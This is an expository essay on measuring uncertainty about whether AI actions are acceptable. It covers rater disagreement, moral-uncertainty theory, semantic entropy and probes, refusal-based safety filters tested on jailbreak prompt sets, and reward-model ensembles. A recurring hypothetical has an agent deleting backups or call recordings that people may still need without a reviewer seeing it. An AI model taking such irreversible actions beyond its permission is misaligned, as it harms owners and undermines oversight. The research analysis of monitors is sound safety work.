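Most labeling projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to show how opinion divides. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the last chatbot reply in each of 350 conversations where people had tried to provoke an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about matters such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of unsafe. The researchers excluded 19 raters for careless work, then compared the majority verdict of the rest with the label of a trust and safety expert, which five other experts had checked.

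The expert and the crowd differed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. A judge that predicted the crowd's majority perfectly would contradict the expert on about a third of the conversations, usually by approving something the expert rejected. Recruiting more raters of the same kind wouldn't help, because a difference this one-sided isn't random noise.

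Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, reanalyzed these ratings to find out why people disagreed. They described each conversation by the concepts present in it, such as "model: changing the subject". For each rater, they then learned short rules that predicted which conversations that person would call unsafe, and compared them with rules learned from the expert labels. They found three causes of disagreement:

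- *Mistakes about the task.* Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions were to judge only the chatbot's reply.
- *Vague guidelines.* Some raters thought it was unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The guidelines didn't say whether changing the subject was enough.
- *Different values.* When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded warmly before moving on to Mount Everest, millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe and older raters tended to accept it.

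Better training would fix the mistakes and clearer wording would fix the vagueness, but neither would make people share the same values. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, because clarifying a guideline often means choosing between values. They describe the dataset as having all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues excluded, so some of the apparent differences in policy may come from careless rating. Replacing people with models doesn't remove the disagreement either. On another safety dataset, each pair of the five language models that Oesterling and colleagues tested disagreed on the labels for 10% to 20% of the items.

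Now suppose that raters split 50/50 on whether the agent may delete the call recordings. The case may be hard, so that each rater is torn and might vote differently tomorrow. The guideline may be vague, so that each rater is confident but they are answering different questions. Or there may be two settled camps, one that puts privacy first and one that puts the injured customers first. The entropy formula for reducible uncertainty can separate the torn raters from the camps, with raters in place of versions of a model:

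H(vote) = E[H(vote | rater)] + I(vote; rater)

The uncertainty is all in the first term if every rater is torn, and all in the second if the raters split into two camps. The second term counted as reducible when it measured differences between versions of a model. With more data about raters, the company can learn which camp a person belongs to, but not which camp is right, so this uncertainty is reducible if the company names the rater in advance and irreducible if it will choose one at random.

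Some evidence suggests that people's positions are stable enough to learn. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, with borderline prompts deliberately overrepresented. They gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 20 points on average. They were off by 25 when it was given everyone's average ratings instead, about the same as with no ratings. Knowing the person therefore helps, although most of the error remains. Knowing their demographic group helps less. Traits such as education, politics and personality explained about 2% of the variance in ratings on their own and 7% in combination, while features of the prompt explained 27%.

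Even with many raters, the votes may not contain enough information to tell the causes apart. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that raters usually have to pick one answer even when they find more than one reasonable. Imagine ten raters who all think that either verdict on the recordings is defensible, and ten others of whom five accept only "acceptable" and five accept only "unacceptable". Both groups could vote five to five. Guerdan and colleagues write the votes as

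O = F(Eθ)

where θ is the distribution of answers raters would endorse on careful thought, E describes their errors, and F describes how they choose when they must pick one. Different values of θ can produce the same O. They recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, in which case all ten raters in the first group would mark both and nobody in the second group would. This affects which judge a company ends up using. When they tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the one that standard validation selected performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

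A judge's forecast should also depend on how the company will use the votes. Suppose 60% of a large population of raters would accept the deletion.

| What the judge forecasts | Calibrated probability of "acceptable" |
|---|---|
| The vote of one randomly chosen rater | 0.60 |
| The majority of 5 randomly chosen raters | 0.68 |
| The majority of 101 randomly chosen raters | 0.98 |
| The ruling of a particular expert | Could be anything |

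If the company trains a judge on the majority verdicts of large panels, the judge should learn to report 0.98 for a deletion that 40% of people reject. That forecasts the majority correctly but hides the disagreement. A judge that reports the vote share instead will look badly underconfident if the company tests it against majority verdicts. If an expert will make the final decision, neither number is right. The DICES results suggest that both may be too high, since the expert there was stricter than the crowd.

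The company should therefore keep the individual votes, because it can compute a majority from them later but can't recover them from a majority label. For most demographic groups in DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found rules identifying conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A judge trained only on the majority's labels couldn't learn that anyone had objected. All of these studies are about conversations, and a later section covers how well annotators agree about what agents may do.

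### When nobody can supply the label

None of these votes settles whether deleting the recordings is morally right. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* considers moral guidance from normative experts and from the people the system affects, and concludes that neither source may be enough alone.

Condorcet's jury theorem is one argument for asking many people. If there is a correct answer, each voter is more likely than not to find it, and voters judge independently, then the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. But people who can see each other's votes don't judge independently. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 participants about everyday dilemmas posted on Reddit. Some then saw how Reddit users had divided, but not their arguments.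 In this group, 15.9% of judgments flipped or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group. Others became more confident. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which someone unsure about morality may doubt.

An agent still has to do something with the recordings. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, ask how to act when we know all the relevant facts but not which moral view is correct. Their default answer is to maximize *expected choiceworthiness*. A moral theory gives each option a choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. We weight that by our credence in the theory, meaning how likely we think it is to be true, and add up the results:

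EC(a) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(a)

Suppose the agent has 80% credence in one moral view, under which keeping private conversations longer than necessary is a minor wrong, and 20% credence in another, under which destroying evidence that injured people may need is a grave wrong.

| Moral view | Credence | Delete | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy matters most | 0.8 | 0 | −2 |
| Evidence of injury matters most | 0.2 | −50 | 0 |
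| Expected choiceworthiness | | −10 | −1.6 |

The agent should keep the recordings, even though it thinks deletion is probably right. In *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue against two rival rules: My Favorite Theory, which follows whichever theory seems most likely to be true, and My Favorite Option, which picks whichever option is most likely to be permissible. Under either rule, the agent would delete the recordings, however bad that would be if deletion were wrong. If the rule of expected choiceworthiness is right, a judge that reports only an 80% chance of acceptability gives the agent too little information. The agent also needs to know how bad the deletion would be if it were unacceptable.

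The −50 is hard to justify, because many theories specify at most how the gaps between options compare within the theory. We can multiply or divide all of such a theory's numbers by 10 without changing its claims. But if the −50 becomes −5, the expected choiceworthiness of deletion rises to −1, and the agent should delete. (The break-even point is −8.) Neither view specifies how many minor violations of privacy are as bad as one grave destruction of evidence.

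MacAskill and colleagues don't claim that such comparisons are always possible. They propose different rules depending on how much information the theories provide, and when theories only rank options, they treat each ranking as a ballot in an election. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that how we compare theories should depend on their content, including the deeper claims that explain their judgments. That might help with two views that share a notion of harm, but it is less clear how it would help with views that have little in common.

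Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, thinks that nothing important depends on solving this problem, because our moral uncertainty usually doesn't affect what we should do. Her main argument is about people who are certain of a false moral view, such as a member of the Mafia who is sincerely certain that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people. If people should act on their moral credences, he should kill them. He would also be blameless, because people who act as they should, given everything they believe, aren't to blame. Harman finds this plainly false and concludes that what people should do depends on the moral truth and their beliefs about the nonmoral facts, not on their moral credences.

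Harman illustrates the difference with two examples. Barbara, a police officer at a shooting range, thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She shouldn't shoot, because she might kill someone. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, but a speaker has made him 10% confident that teaching women to drive is gravely wrong. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would require Bob to break his promise if the supposed wrong is grave enough. Harman thinks he should obviously teach her, since he knows all the relevant facts and, if he refused, would be treating her worse than her brother because she is a woman.

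Defenders of expected choiceworthiness can reply that it is a theory of rational choice, not of blame. MacAskill and colleagues call an option "appropriate" if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would prefer it. The killer's choice could be appropriate in this sense even if it was wrong and he was to blame for it. Tarsney similarly derives what rationality requires of a person from their beliefs about what is objectively valuable. Defenders can also say that Bob shouldn't have given the speaker 10% credence. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether their rule uses the credences people have or the ones they ought to have. Harman would answer that ethics is hard, and that people can think about it carefully and still reach terrible conclusions.

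The reply about rationality seems right to me as far as the company is concerned, because no one can follow the instruction "do what is actually right" without already knowing what is right.

 

Harman's examples still matter for an agent that consults a judge. In another of them, Betsy can press a button but doesn't know what it does. An adviser whose values she rightly trusts says that pressing it is probably a minor duty but has a 10% chance of being gravely wrong. Harman thinks Betsy should hold back, because the adviser's doubt is evidence that the button might, for example, kill someone. A low score from a judge can likewise be evidence that the recordings contain something the agent has missed. But Harman thinks a person should press the button if the adviser's doubt came only from a false moral view, such as that it is gravely wrong to allow gay marriage. How much weight the agent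 should give the score therefore depends on whether it reflects a fact about the recordings or a mistaken standard.

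## What methods built for answers report about actions

Training a judge requires labeled verdicts, which are expensive, so a company might hope to reuse an uncertainty method that researchers built for answers. Six common ones are sequence likelihood, semantic entropy, verbalized confidence, P(True), activation probes and conformal prediction. All of them will produce an output for a proposed deletion, just as they do for a trivia answer. Whether that output is related to permission depends on the method's *target*, the quantity it estimates.

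### What each method estimates

*Sequence likelihood* is the probability that a model assigns to the exact text it produced. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the likelihood of the whole text *s* in response to a prompt *x*. Researchers usually report its negative logarithm:

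NLL(s) = −Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, x)

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how typical a command's wording is of what the model writes after the prompt, and it depends heavily on length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token command has an NLL of 1.5 bits and a forty-token command has an NLL of 6.1 bits.

*Semantic entropy* removes the dependence on wording. One samples several outputs, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

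H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of samples in group *c*. The target is how much the model's outputs vary in meaning.

Both methods measure the policy's indecision, meaning how widely its probability is spread over what it might write or do. Indecision is a reasonable proxy for error on questions of fact, because a model that lacks a fact often guesses, and its guesses differ from sample to sample. The proxy fails when a model has learned a misconception and repeats it every time. There is no general reason to expect indecision to indicate whether an action is allowed, since a policy can settle on a plan without any information about whether the plan is permitted.

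*Verbalized confidence* is a probability that the model states in words, so it applies to whatever event the model is asked about. The model can be asked how likely a command is to free 200 gigabytes, which is a question about success, or how likely the senior engineer, with full access to the logs, would be to approve the command, which is a question about acceptability.

*P(True)* prompts the model with a proposed answer and the question of whether it is true or false, then uses the probability of the token "True" as the estimate. What this estimate measures also depends on the question. If the question is whether the engineer would approve, the probability of "yes" is an estimate of how likely she is to approve.

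An *activation probe* uses a model's internal activations to estimate whatever its training labels record. *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains its probe on disagreement among sampled answers, so the probe still estimates indecision, but with less computation. A probe trained on the engineer's verdicts would estimate those verdicts instead.

*Conformal prediction* turns another method's scores into a set of possible labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Suppose the engineer has reviewed 99 commands. For each, the company computes one minus the probability the judge gave her verdict, then sorts the 99 results and uses the 90th smallest as the threshold. For a new command, the set includes every verdict for which one minus the judge's probability is at or below that threshold. If the new command comes from the same source as the other 99, the set will contain the engineer's verdict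 at least 90% of the time. When the set contains both "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the agent should ask.

The guarantee is an average over all commands, so it can hold even when the procedure misses every unacceptable one. If the engineer approves 95% of commands, a procedure that always outputs only "acceptable" satisfies the 90% guarantee. The company can instead set a separate threshold using only commands she rejected, so that at least 90% of unacceptable commands get a set that includes "unacceptable". This requires at least nine rejected commands, and far more for the threshold to be stable.

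| Method | Target | What would make it estimate acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | How probable the exact wording is | Nothing, while the text is the policy's own plan |
| Semantic entropy | How much sampled outputs differ in meaning | Nothing, while the samples are the policy's own plans |
| Verbalized confidence | The event that the question names | A different question |
| P(True) | The event that the question names | A different question |
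| Activation probe | Its training label | Different training labels |
| Conformal prediction | A set that contains the label at a chosen rate | Different calibration labels |

One could sample verdicts from a judge instead of plans from the policy. The entropy would then measure how much the judge's verdicts vary, which is closer to uncertainty about whether the behavior is acceptable. But a judge that gives the same wrong verdict every time still has an entropy of zero.

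Changing the question or the labels changes a method's target, so its accuracy has to be measured again. The usual evidence is closely tied to questions of fact. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, for example, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and measured confidence by the calibrated probability of the chosen option and by a separate rating on a ten-step verbal scale. The probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the rating did, but both predicted which questions a model would decline when it later had that choice. When the researchers raised an internal confidence signal in Google's Gemma 3 27B, it declined fewer questions. If an agent uses a similar signal to decide whether to proceed, it will be most willing to run the commands it is surest will work, whether or not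 it has permission. The experiment could not have shown this, because every question was about a fact.

Methods built for answers also have a weaker record with agents than with short answers, even at predicting task success. Oh and colleagues tested likelihood, entropy and stated confidence on simulated customer-service tasks, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. Across two kinds of task, the AUROC for predicting success ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a forecast based only on how many steps the agent had taken.

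### Ten sampled plans

Suppose the company samples its agent's plan for freeing disk space ten times, and all ten plans delete the backups. Even if every plan is worded differently, they form one group with p(c) = 1, so the semantic entropy is 0.

An entropy of 0 suggests that the agent will propose deletion if asked again. Ten samples don't make this certain, because an agent that picks another plan a quarter of the time would still propose deletion ten times in a row about 6% of the time. The entropy also doesn't indicate whether the company would allow the deletion. The agent would produce the same ten plans whether a written policy required the deletion or a legal order it didn't know about prohibited it.

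Now suppose that five plans clear old logs with one standard tool and five clear the same logs with another. Both tools are harmless and the company lets the agent use either. There are two groups with p(c) = 0.5, so

H = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit

With two groups, this is the highest entropy possible, yet P(acceptable) is close to 1 whichever tool the agent picks.

| Ten sampled plans | Semantic entropy | P(acceptable) |
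|---|---|---|
| All delete the backups | 0 bits | Unknown |
| Five use one harmless log cleaner, five use another | 1 bit | Close to 1 |
| Five delete the backups, five ask the owner first | 1 bit | Unknown for deletion, close to 1 for asking |

If a company sent plans to the engineer whenever entropy exceeded half a bit, she would review the log-cleaning plans, but the backups would be deleted without her review. The company could fix the second row by grouping both log-cleaning plans together as "acceptable plans", but it would have to judge which plans are acceptable before it could compute the entropy.

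The third row is more favorable to the method, since the agent's indecision there might come from doubt about permission. Its training may have taught it to check with owners. But the entropy is the same as for the log cleaners, and the company could reduce it to zero without changing what the owner wants by sampling at temperature 0, a setting that makes the model choose its most probable token each time.

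### Uncertainty and refusals

*Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that indecision does reveal unacceptable behavior. Tomani and colleagues tested three seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. One had only the initial training on text, one (Vicuna) had further training on example conversations, and one had RLHF. The prompts came from AttaQ and AutoDAN, two collections designed to provoke harmful replies. For the RLHF version, rejecting replies with a high negative log-likelihood (NLL) removed 70% of the unsafe replies on AttaQ, along with 30% of the safe ones. On AutoDAN, it removed 99% of the unsafe replies and 10% of the safe ones.

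One explanation is that the likely replies were stock refusals. The main results used a keyword label, which depends on whether a reply contains a refusal phrase. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a typical method, which converts the reply to lower case, searches it for phrases such as "sorry" or "unable to assist", and counts any match as a refusal. Such a label is only a rough guide to safety. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) shows replies that refuse at first and then supply the harmful content, and others that never refuse but contain nothing harmful. If safety training makes a model repeat a few short refusals, those refusals will have a low NLL, and a score that detects them will appear to detect safety.

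The other two versions of Llama 2 fit this explanation. With keyword labels, each score had the following AUROC for picking out unsafe replies.

| Version and prompts | NLL | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training only, AttaQ | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna, AttaQ | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| RLHF, AttaQ | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Initial training only, AutoDAN | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Vicuna, AutoDAN | 0.68 | 0.33 |
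| RLHF, AutoDAN | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Vicuna gave safe replies to 54% of the AttaQ prompts, so there were plenty of both safe and unsafe replies, but neither score could separate them. On AutoDAN, the semantic entropy scores of 0.24 and 0.33 mean that unsafe replies were usually more consistent than safe ones in the versions without RLHF. The link between uncertainty and safety in the RLHF version therefore came from that training.

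Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, found the same pattern in four newer small models from the Llama and Qwen families. Across 1,000 attempts to provoke harmful replies, the average entropy per token was 0.37 to 0.68 lower for refusals than for harmful replies. Because this is an average over tokens, the shorter length of refusals can't fully explain the gap. Shen and colleagues attribute it to safety training, which repeats refusals until the model's probability concentrates on a few templates, while a harmful reply takes the model into less familiar text. The two entropy distributions still overlap a good deal. If both were bell curves of equal width, the reported differences would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.66 to 0.76.

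But a keyword artifact alone doesn't explain all of Tomani and colleagues' results. Three people judged each AutoDAN reply, and their majority verdicts matched the keyword labels exactly. On those prompts, the replies with refusal phrases were the safe ones, so the filter did remove unsafe replies.

The second result comes from relabeling the AttaQ replies with Llama Guard, a safety classifier that doesn't depend on a list of phrases. For the RLHF version, the AUROC of NLL rose from 0.78 to 0.98, while that of semantic entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.52, about chance. A count of hedge words such as "perhaps" rose from 0.51, also about chance, to 0.92. NLL's higher AUROC suggests that it detects more than the keywords. However, both NLL and the number of hedge words grow with the length of a reply, so under the new labels both may have been detecting long replies. Llama Guard's labels are also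 doubtful, since it marked every AutoDAN reply as safe when people had found 7.5% of them unsafe.

The stock-refusal explanation therefore seems mostly right, though refusing was usually the right response. Every prompt in the test was meant to provoke harm. A test of acceptability would also need harmless requests, where a fluent refusal is a mistake, and harmful replies that the model has practiced as thoroughly as its refusals. Semantic entropy, the score that best isolates indecision between courses of action, was the one that fell to chance when the labels changed. An agent that has run the same cleanup command thousands of times in training will also produce it with high likelihood, even when someone still needs the files.

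### Asking a model about risk

Verbalized confidence and P(True) at least allow the right question. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, tested both on safety risk, along with activation probes. They let a model write the first ten tokens of a reply and then estimated how likely the finished reply was to be unsafe:

C = P(J(R) = 1 | x, S)

Here *x* is the prompt, *S* is the state of the model after those ten tokens, *R* is the finished reply, and *J* is a fixed judge that outputs 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The estimate of *C* is the share of 16 sampled completions of the reply for which *J* output 1.

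This target combines the continuations the policy may write with a judge that gives each one a definite verdict. If eight continuations contain working instructions for a crime and eight turn into refusals, *C* is 0.5, although each of the 16 is easy to judge. If all 16 instead give the same borderline medical advice and the judge labels it unsafe, *C* is 1, although careful reviewers would split evenly on it. In the earlier formula, P(acceptable | o) is exactly 0 or 1 for every possible outcome, so the variance from the standard is zero by construction.

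Huang and colleagues compared each method's estimates with *C* on three open models with eight or nine billion parameters and three sets of safety prompts. Averaged over the nine combinations, the results were:

| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| P(True) | 0.276 | 0.283 |
| Linear activation probe | 0.519 | 0.597 |
| ProbGuard, trained on this target | 0.029 | 0.037 |

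Answering 0.5 every time would give a Brier score of at most 0.25, because no value of *C* is more than 0.5 away. The linear probe did worse than that in all nine combinations, P(True) in seven, and verbalized confidence in two. So these self-assessment methods, developed for correctness, weren't calibrated for this kind of risk, at least in small models that had seen only ten tokens of the reply. The probe's errors are so large that it may have been tracking something else. For example, a probe that detects harmful requests would give high scores even when the model is about to refuse. ProbGuard, a separate model, did well, which indicates that the first ten steps contain enough information for a method trained on *C* to predict it.

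A different judge would have produced a different target. Huang and colleagues trained their own judge and compared it with three general-purpose models on 1,000 replies that already had safety labels. All four caught at least 94% of the unsafe replies, but their own judge flagged only 5.8% of the safe ones, while Gemini 3 Pro flagged 39%, GPT-5 41% and DeepSeek-R1 49%. If the dataset labels all 16 continuations safe and each judge errs at its average rate, *C* will be about 0.06 under their judge and 0.41 under GPT-5. Sampling error is smaller: in one test, using 128 continuations instead of 16 changed the safe-or-unsafe decision for only 3.6% of the replies. More samples make *C* more precise but won't show whether GPT-5 or the smaller judge applies the right standard.

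### Indecision about moral choices

Indecision might be more informative when the model's task is to choose what someone ought to do. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied semantic entropy to such choices in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They wrote 687 scenarios in which one of two actions was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 in which neither was, such as deciding whether to help a terminally ill parent die. They put the scenarios to 28 models of the time and mapped each reply to one of the two actions, so that "I would stop" and "the first option" counted as the same choice. They call the entropy of the resulting distribution *action entropy*.

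Most models reliably chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios, and most were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. On average, action entropy was higher where people would find the choice harder, which is the strongest argument for treating it as a sign of moral doubt.

Some models, however, were uncertain in clear scenarios, and some had firm preferences in ambiguous ones. OpenAI's GPT-4, two early versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2 agreed especially strongly with one another. Their agreement may reflect similar training data or similar instructions to human raters, and it doesn't make assisted suicide a clear case.

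Scherrer and colleagues also asked every question in six forms, by combining three templates with both orders of the two actions. This lets them separate two sources of entropy. If *z* stands for the form of the question and all forms count equally, then

H(average choice) = average of H(choice | z) + disagreement between forms

The first term on the right is how undecided the model is when the form of the question stays the same. The second, again a mutual information, is how much its choice depends on the form. Consider a model that always picks whichever action is listed first. It is completely decided on each form, so the first term is zero. Averaged over both orders, it chooses each action half the time, so its total entropy is one bit, all from the order of the options. A company that asked only one form would miss this dependence. Scherrer and colleagues found that sensitivity to form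 explained some models' uncertainty in clear scenarios, while other models were uncertain whatever the form.

The summary *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* acknowledges that the survey was narrow. The survey covered only norm violations, presented only in English and as isolated questions, although people mostly use these models in longer conversations.

Later models were less indecisive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) applied the same entropy measure to four of them, asking each question six times, and found them generally consistent, with Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash the most consistent and OpenAI's o3 the least. The instructions required a clear stance, which discourages expressing doubt. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models expressed indecision in very few dilemmas about who should receive a kidney, whereas people did so across most kinds of scenario.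 Training probably made the models commit to an answer. This is more plausible than the dilemmas having become easier for models than for people, so low entropy probably doesn't show that a choice is uncontested.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested what such consistency is worth. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had four models assign blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or decline to decide. For 200 of the conflicts they sampled 15 verdicts per model and scaled the entropy so that 0 means the same verdict every time and 1 means an even spread over the five options. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055. Qwen2.5 averaged 0.093 and DeepSeek V3 0.157. (They sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which lowers entropy compared with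 the temperature of 1 that Scherrer and colleagues used.)

They then had another model rewrite the stories without changing the conflict. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as the models' verdicts changed between runs on the original text. Changing the point of view, for example by telling the story in the third person and calling the narrator "the main person", altered 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories of all kinds and found that all preserved the conflict.

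The format of the task mattered even more. On a sample of 1,200 stories, van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether a model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, and where the instructions appeared. Verdicts under these structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. So a company could sample a model 15 times and get the same verdict each time, then get a different one by asking for the explanation first.

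The higher a model's entropy on the original story, the more often its verdict changed after a rewrite, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.71 depending on the model. High entropy therefore suggests that a verdict is fragile, but low entropy with a single prompt is poor evidence that it is stable. Neither shows whether the verdict is right by any stated standard, because the experiment measured changes in verdicts without an answer key.

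### Comparing confidence on facts and morals

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options and an answer key. They converted the moral questions to this format from ETHICS, a benchmark on commonsense morality, duties, justice and virtues. They then repeated each question with an added claim that experts or most respondents favored one option.

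On questions of fact, models were on average 1.58 times as likely to drop a wrong answer when the note favored the right one as they were to drop a right answer when the note favored the wrong one. On moral questions the average ratio was 1.04, so the models followed good and bad advice about equally. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models lack an independent sense of the right moral answer to check the advice against.

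The models' accuracy before any advice makes that conclusion doubtful. On facts it averaged 69.1% and ranged from 53.0% to 84.7%, with stronger models generally doing better. On moral questions it averaged 50.3%, where guessing would give 50%, and all nine models scored between 47.9% and 53.4%. GPT-4o, the best of the nine on facts, got 48.6%. It is hard to believe that GPT-4o can only guess whether ordinary behavior is acceptable. When every model scores near chance regardless of ability, a flaw in the items or labels is the first explanation to consider.

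Kim and Flanigan's robustness check strengthens the suspicion. They repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models initially gave the same answer. Their counts imply that 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions, or 67%, met this condition. Nine coin flips would agree that closely only 18% of the time, so the models were not guessing independently. Yet their answers matched the label only 51% of the time on these moral questions, compared with 78% on the questions of fact that met the same condition.

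Two faults could produce this pattern without showing anything about moral judgment. The conversion to A and B may have damaged the questions or scrambled the labels, in which case the models could agree on sensible answers that are marked wrong half the time. Or the models may share a tendency such as choosing the first option. Because Kim and Flanigan made A the labeled answer in exactly half the questions, that tendency would also produce high agreement and 50% accuracy.

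Either fault would also explain the ratio of 1.04. The ratio compares two conditions in which the note contradicts the model's initial answer, and they differ only in whether that answer is labeled right or wrong. If the labels are unrelated to the models' answers, they split the questions at random, and the two rates should be equal.

One of Kim and Flanigan's findings depends less on the labels. For seven of the models, they recorded the probability of the initial answer and counted how often misleading advice changed answers that had matched the label.

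| Probability of the initial answer | Changed on facts | Changed on morals |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 57.7% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| Above 0.9 | 19.3% | 41.2% |

Factual answers with a higher probability were harder to change, but moral answers with a probability above 0.9 were not. Someone who had learned from factual questions to trust high-probability answers would therefore be misled on moral ones. But these figures pool seven models that differ greatly. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest, changed its moral answers only 11.5% of the time overall and its factual answers 67.9% of the time. If most of the low-probability answers came from that model, it could account for much of the contrast in the first row. Kim and Flanigan call the analysis exploratory, and in a test across models the gap above 0.9 was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

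## Uncertainty in reward models and safety classifiers

Reward models and safety classifiers learn from people's judgments of behavior, so their uncertainty is closer to uncertainty about acceptability than the uncertainty measured by methods designed to check answers. A reward model learns to predict which of two outputs people prefer, and developers use its scores to train other models. A safety classifier, or guard model, learns to label a single prompt or reply as safe or unsafe, and companies use it to block harmful content.

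### What a preference score measures

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. The reward model gives each output *y* to a prompt *x* a score r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers *y* to another output *y′* is then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula predicts the outputs people chose.

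The four commands that the senior engineer reviewed at the start show that this probability isn't P(acceptable). She approved both in the first row below and rejected both in the second.

| Pair of commands | Scores | P(first preferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary build files, or restart a test server | 3 and 1 | 0.88 |
| Delete last year's customer backups, or copy the customer list to an outside server | −3 and −5 | 0.88 |
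| The same two unacceptable commands, with 10 added to each score | 7 and 5 | 0.88 |

The sign of a command's score doesn't show whether the command is acceptable. As the third row shows, adding 10 to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so both versions fit the training data equally well. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, so a score of 7 on one request can't be compared with a score of 5 on another.

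The company could anchor the scale by having people compare every command with doing nothing. The formula would then give the probability that someone prefers the command to doing nothing, which is closer to what the company needs. But people can prefer to leave a server alone and still think the cleanup was allowed.

The 0.88 does express one kind of uncertainty, because it implies that people would choose the other output 12% of the time. Training labels often omit this information. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note that a rater who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure produce the same label. They suggest recording raters' confidence and training on it with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. The usual Bradley-Terry loss is already a proper scoring rule for the choice itself, so most of the benefit probably comes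 from recording the confidence.

### Ensembles and Bayesian last layers

An ordinary reward model outputs one score, with no indication of how much more training data might change it. The most common remedy is an ensemble, a set of *K* reward models that differ in their random starting points or in the data they see. The ensemble's score is the mean, and its uncertainty is the standard deviation:

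r̄ = (1/K) Σ rₖ

u = √( Σ (rₖ − r̄)² / (K − 1) )

Suppose five members score two ways of handling the old backups.

| Action | The five scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 2, 1, 0, 3, −1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Ask the owner first | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.16 |

The two actions have equal mean scores, so the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer deletion is 0.5. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, bounds this probability by pairing the highest plausible score for one action with the lowest for the other. If scores within one standard deviation of the mean count as plausible, the probability could be between 0.15 and 0.85.

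The arbitrary constant in reward scores can also make ensemble members appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose one member scores two actions 1 and 2, and another scores them 11 and 12. Both score the second action one point higher, but the standard deviation of each action's score across the two members is 7.1. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this with a training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

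The penalty makes the members' scores comparable, but it doesn't set zero as the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. It would pull the scores of the two rejected commands from −3 and −5 toward 1 and −1, so the less bad one would get a positive score even though both are unacceptable.

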